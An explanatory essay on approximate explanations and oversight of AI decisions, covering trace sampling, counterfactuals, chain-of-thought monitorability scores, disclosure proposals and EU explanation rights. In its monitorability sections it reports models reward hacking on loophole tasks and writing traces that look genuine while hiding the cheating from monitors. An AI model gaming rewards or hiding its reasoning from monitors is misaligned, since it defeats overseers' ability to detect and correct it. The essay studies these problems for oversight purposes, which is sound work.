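An approximate explanation is more useful to an auditor if it comes with a limit on how much the omitted factors could have changed the result. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who scores below 600, and the omitted factors can't change a score by more than 20 points in total. Those factors couldn't have changed the outcome for an applicant who scored 540, but they could have for one who scored 590. Even in the first case, the model may have used the applicant's sex without changing the outcome, so if the law forbids any use of that factor, showing that the omitted factors had little influence isn't enough.

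Some logical provers can certify such limits, but worst-case ablation can't certify them for circuits. Reasoning traces come with no such limits, so overseers often have to sample more of them.

### How many reruns are enough

If a factor appears in 10 percent of independently sampled traces, the chance that n traces all miss it is 0.9ⁿ. For ten traces, that is 0.35. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the factor at least once, an overseer needs

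n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4,

so 29 traces. The number rises quickly for rarer factors.

| Share of traces that show the factor | Chance that 10 traces all miss it | Traces needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 2% | 82% | 149 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

The calculation assumes that each run is a fresh random sample. A deterministic search that prunes the factor will prune it every time, so all 29 reruns produce the same explanation. To find what the search dropped, the overseer has to change it, for example by widening the beam or forcing the factor into a candidate and checking its score.

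Reruns also reveal only the influences that appear in the traces. In the thyroid experiments, the influence of the patient's sex almost never appeared there, so reading more traces would hardly have helped. Changing the patient's sex and comparing the answers does reveal the influence, but takes many runs. If the change moves the share of a certain answer from 40 to 50 percent, a standard statistical test needs about 385 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

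An overseer can use an approximate explanation to learn what the system tends to do, but an investigator reviewing a recorded decision also needs the original trace of the run that produced it.

### What would change the decision

Counterfactual explanations are meant to tell people what would have led to a different decision. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) describes them as changes to the input, ideally minimal, that alter the outcome. An example is "With an income of €32,000, we would have approved the loan." The lender can test this by entering the new income and running the model again.

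Approximate search is fairly safe here by that test. If the search misses the smallest change, the applicant may be advised to earn €4,000 more when €1,500 would have been enough. The advice is still correct, though more demanding than necessary.

Other explanations need the same test before anyone treats them as advice. A reader who relied on the two most probable proofs in the benefits example, or on the negative Shapley value for the approved applicant's debt, would have made wrong predictions.

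The lender has to run the test on the model that makes the decisions, since a quantised copy may respond differently. If the model samples its answers, the lender should report how often the changed application succeeds, because a single approval could be due to chance. A change that an applicant makes in real life can also alter other details in the application. For example, an applicant who changes jobs to earn more will have spent less time in their current job, which may count against them.

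### Comparing many cases

An auditor checking whether a system treats two groups alike can tolerate large errors in individual cases, provided the errors are random. Suppose every claimant in both groups has an exact probability of 0.80 of qualifying. In the first group, each claimant has one proof with that probability. In the second, each has three independent proofs, each with a probability of 0.415, which combine to 1 − 0.585³ ≈ 0.80.

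Estimating each probability from 100 random draws gives a typical error of 0.04 per claimant. Averaged over 1,000 claimants, the error is about 0.001, so the auditor correctly finds no difference. A prover that keeps only the best proof gives 0.80 for everyone in the first group and 0.415 for everyone in the second. The auditor then sees a false gap of 0.385 in claim strength, and adding more cases makes the gap look more certain.

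Pruning introduces more bias when the evidence is spread over several proofs, so the bias doesn't cancel out when the two groups are compared, as it would if it were the same size in both. The auditor could detect the problem by running exact inference, or keeping many more proofs, for a random sample of claimants from each group.

### Legibility and coverage

For language models, oversight often means reading traces. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, define monitorability as whether a monitor can use the trace to tell if a model is taking dangerous actions. Testing this fully takes a lot of computation, so they propose two cheaper scores, which a second language model assigns on a scale from 0 to 4:

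- **Legibility:** whether a person with the user's language skills can follow the trace.
- **Coverage:** whether the trace contains all the reasoning that a person with the user's expertise would need to reach the same answer.

A complete argument in a foreign language can score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. The test uses only difficult problems that the model solved, because solving one suggests that the necessary reasoning took place somewhere.

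Emmons and colleagues tested the scores by deliberately damaging good traces. Encoding the text or filling it with nonsense words sharply reduced legibility. Deleting steps reduced coverage but often left legibility intact, so a legibility score alone would miss much of what pruning or shortening removes. Undamaged traces from five 2025 models scored between 97 and nearly 100 percent of the maximum for legibility, and between 95 and 99 percent for coverage.

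Coverage can show that a trace skips a step, but it may not show that the trace omits something that influenced the answer. Suppose a model follows a colleague's opinion, and its trace gives a sound clinical argument without mentioning the colleague. A reader can still follow the argument to the answer, so the trace could get the highest score. Emmons and colleagues say that their scores don't measure faithfulness. The scores also exclude wrong answers, which are often the ones an overseer most needs to understand.

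### How much a trace can tell a monitor

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, define the benefit of a trace as uplift. This is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the trace, minus that of the best monitor that reads only the prompt. They prove that

0 ≤ uplift ≤ √(2I),

where I is the mutual information between the trace and the property the monitor is looking for, given the prompt. Mutual information measures how much the trace reduces a reader's uncertainty about the property. If I is 0.005 in natural-logarithm units, even a perfect monitor can gain at most 10 percentage points of accuracy from the trace.

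A trace can be informative about the output and still be useless to a monitor. For example, it might show whether a program will use a loop but not whether the program will cheat on its tests. So even if a model needs the trace to produce its output, a monitor may not find what it is looking for there.

The ideal monitor does a form of exact inference. It checks every output that could follow the trace for the property and weights each result by that output's probability. A real monitor is usually a language model that estimates the answer. Anwar and colleagues divide its error into two parts. The information gap comes from misjudging which outputs the trace will lead to, and the elicitation error comes from misjudging whether those outputs have the property. Using the monitored model as its own monitor removes the information gap, because the same model generates the outputs from its traces,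 but it can still misjudge whether they have the property.

They then trained models with 7 billion parameters on three tasks with loopholes. The coding task rewarded programs that passed two visible tests, even if they failed a hidden third one. The maths task accepted any negative number as correct. The third task, translating mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, accepted any statement that compiled, including meaningless ones. The table shows the coverage of the final models' traces, out of 4.

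| Training reward | Coding | Maths | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task, plus a bonus for satisfying a monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| The same, plus a bonus for mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Legibility was above 3.9 in every case, so it did not indicate a problem. Coverage could also mislead, since it rose on two of the three tasks even though the bonus for satisfying a monitor made the monitor less accurate on all three. In the maths task, models learned to write what looked like a genuine solution and then answer with a negative number. This sometimes happened even without the bonus.

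The mutual-information bonus rewards a model when an output is more probable given the trace that accompanies it than given the model's other traces for the same prompt. The bonus largely kept the monitor accurate on coding and maths, with a weaker effect on Lean. But a trace written to justify an answer already chosen can also have high mutual information with that answer.

Anwar and colleagues' theory covers properties that someone could judge from the prompt and the output, such as whether a program cheats. They say it is unclear whether their analysis also applies to properties of the computation, such as whether a diagnosis depended on the patient's sex.

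### What developers could disclose

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026), Davies and Bearman list five conditions for monitoring to work and propose a disclosure for each. The last column of the table applies these disclosures to damage from approximations.

| Condition | Proposed disclosure | Damage it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a trace and needs it for complex reasoning | Access to raw traces and details of the architecture for qualified outsiders | Misleading summaries; a move to reasoning in internal vectors |
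| People can read the trace | A legibility score from 0 to 4 | Text that compression has made hard to follow |
| The trace reflects the actual computation | Scores on several faithfulness tests | Influences that no longer appear after shortening or quantisation |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that evades it | Losses that hide the kinds of harm in the test |
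| The trace adds something to watching the model's actions | Detection rates from actions only, the trace only, and both | A trace so reduced that it no longer helps |

The faithfulness tests are the best at revealing this kind of damage, but no single test catches every failure. Davies and Bearman recommend at least three kinds: planting a hint in the prompt, altering the trace, and rewording the trace to see whether its exact wording carried hidden information.

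These tests are informative only if developers run them on the version that people use. The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-14B passed far fewer planted-bias tests than the original, and reporting only the original's score would have hidden this. Davies and Bearman ask for faithfulness scores before and after post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour. Scores before and after compression would be just as useful.

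None of the five scores would directly show that a system had picked its displayed trace from 64 candidates. Outsiders could discover this if they had access to the rejected traces and the scorer.

Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind fully disclosed only the last of the five items and partly disclosed the other four. Disclosure also doesn't prevent monitorability from declining. In September 2026 OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models, but still released the model.

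### Must a separate explanation be wrong?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in a 2019 article that an explanation separate from the model must sometimes be wrong. If it always matched what the model computes, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and a person looking at one case may be unable to tell whether the explanation is wrong there. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin therefore recommends models simple enough for people to understand directly.

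This argument is strongest against a second model meant to reproduce the first one's behaviour in every case. It is weaker against explanations with a narrower scope. For example, a tested counterfactual leaves out most of the model but is still accurate about the applicant's case. A separate explanation can therefore be faithful even if it is incomplete.

Serving its purpose is enough to justify an explanation only when the purpose has a test that a false explanation would fail, such as whether following the explanation's advice changes the decision. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* lists purposes that include building trust, fixing errors, finding bias and meeting legal requirements. A false explanation can serve some of these. For example, a customer may trust a lender more after reading an invented reason.

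*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues for justification instead of explanation. It criticises common approaches for neglecting whether people can act on an explanation and whether it matches how the system reached its result. A justification shows that a decision is right under the relevant rules, which is what an official reviewing an approved claim needs. But a lender could validly justify a refusal even if its model had also relied on the applicant's sex.

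Replacing a complex model with a simple one, as Rudin recommends, makes the explanation exact but can change decisions. If a lender switches to ten simple rules that agree with its old model 90 percent of the time, one applicant in ten gets a different answer. The new decisions may be better, and Rudin argues that simple models are often just as accurate on well-structured data. Nobody has a comparably simple substitute for a large language model, so its overseers have to work with partial explanations and match them to the task.

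### What European law requires

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness as too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. According to an Austrian court, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy, which contradicted the assessment.

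Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the explicit mention of this right is in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the main point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), ruling that people can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

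"Actually applied" requires an explanation to be faithful, so an account based on equal weights fails if the real score used different ones. The Court held that a complex formula or a description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. But the person must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used, so a short list of top factors may omit too much. For credit profiles, the Court said a national court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. An approximate search can provide this if the company tests the search's answer on the real system.

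Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III when a decision relies on the system and has legal or similarly significant effects, even if a person makes the final decision. "Main elements" seems to allow some omissions, but the Act doesn't specify how large they can be.

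It is unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, left Article 86 unchanged, but under it the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk will not apply until 2 December 2027. As of December 2026, the right therefore appears to be in force, but the rules that determine which systems it covers do not yet apply. The GDPR right that the Court interpreted already applies.
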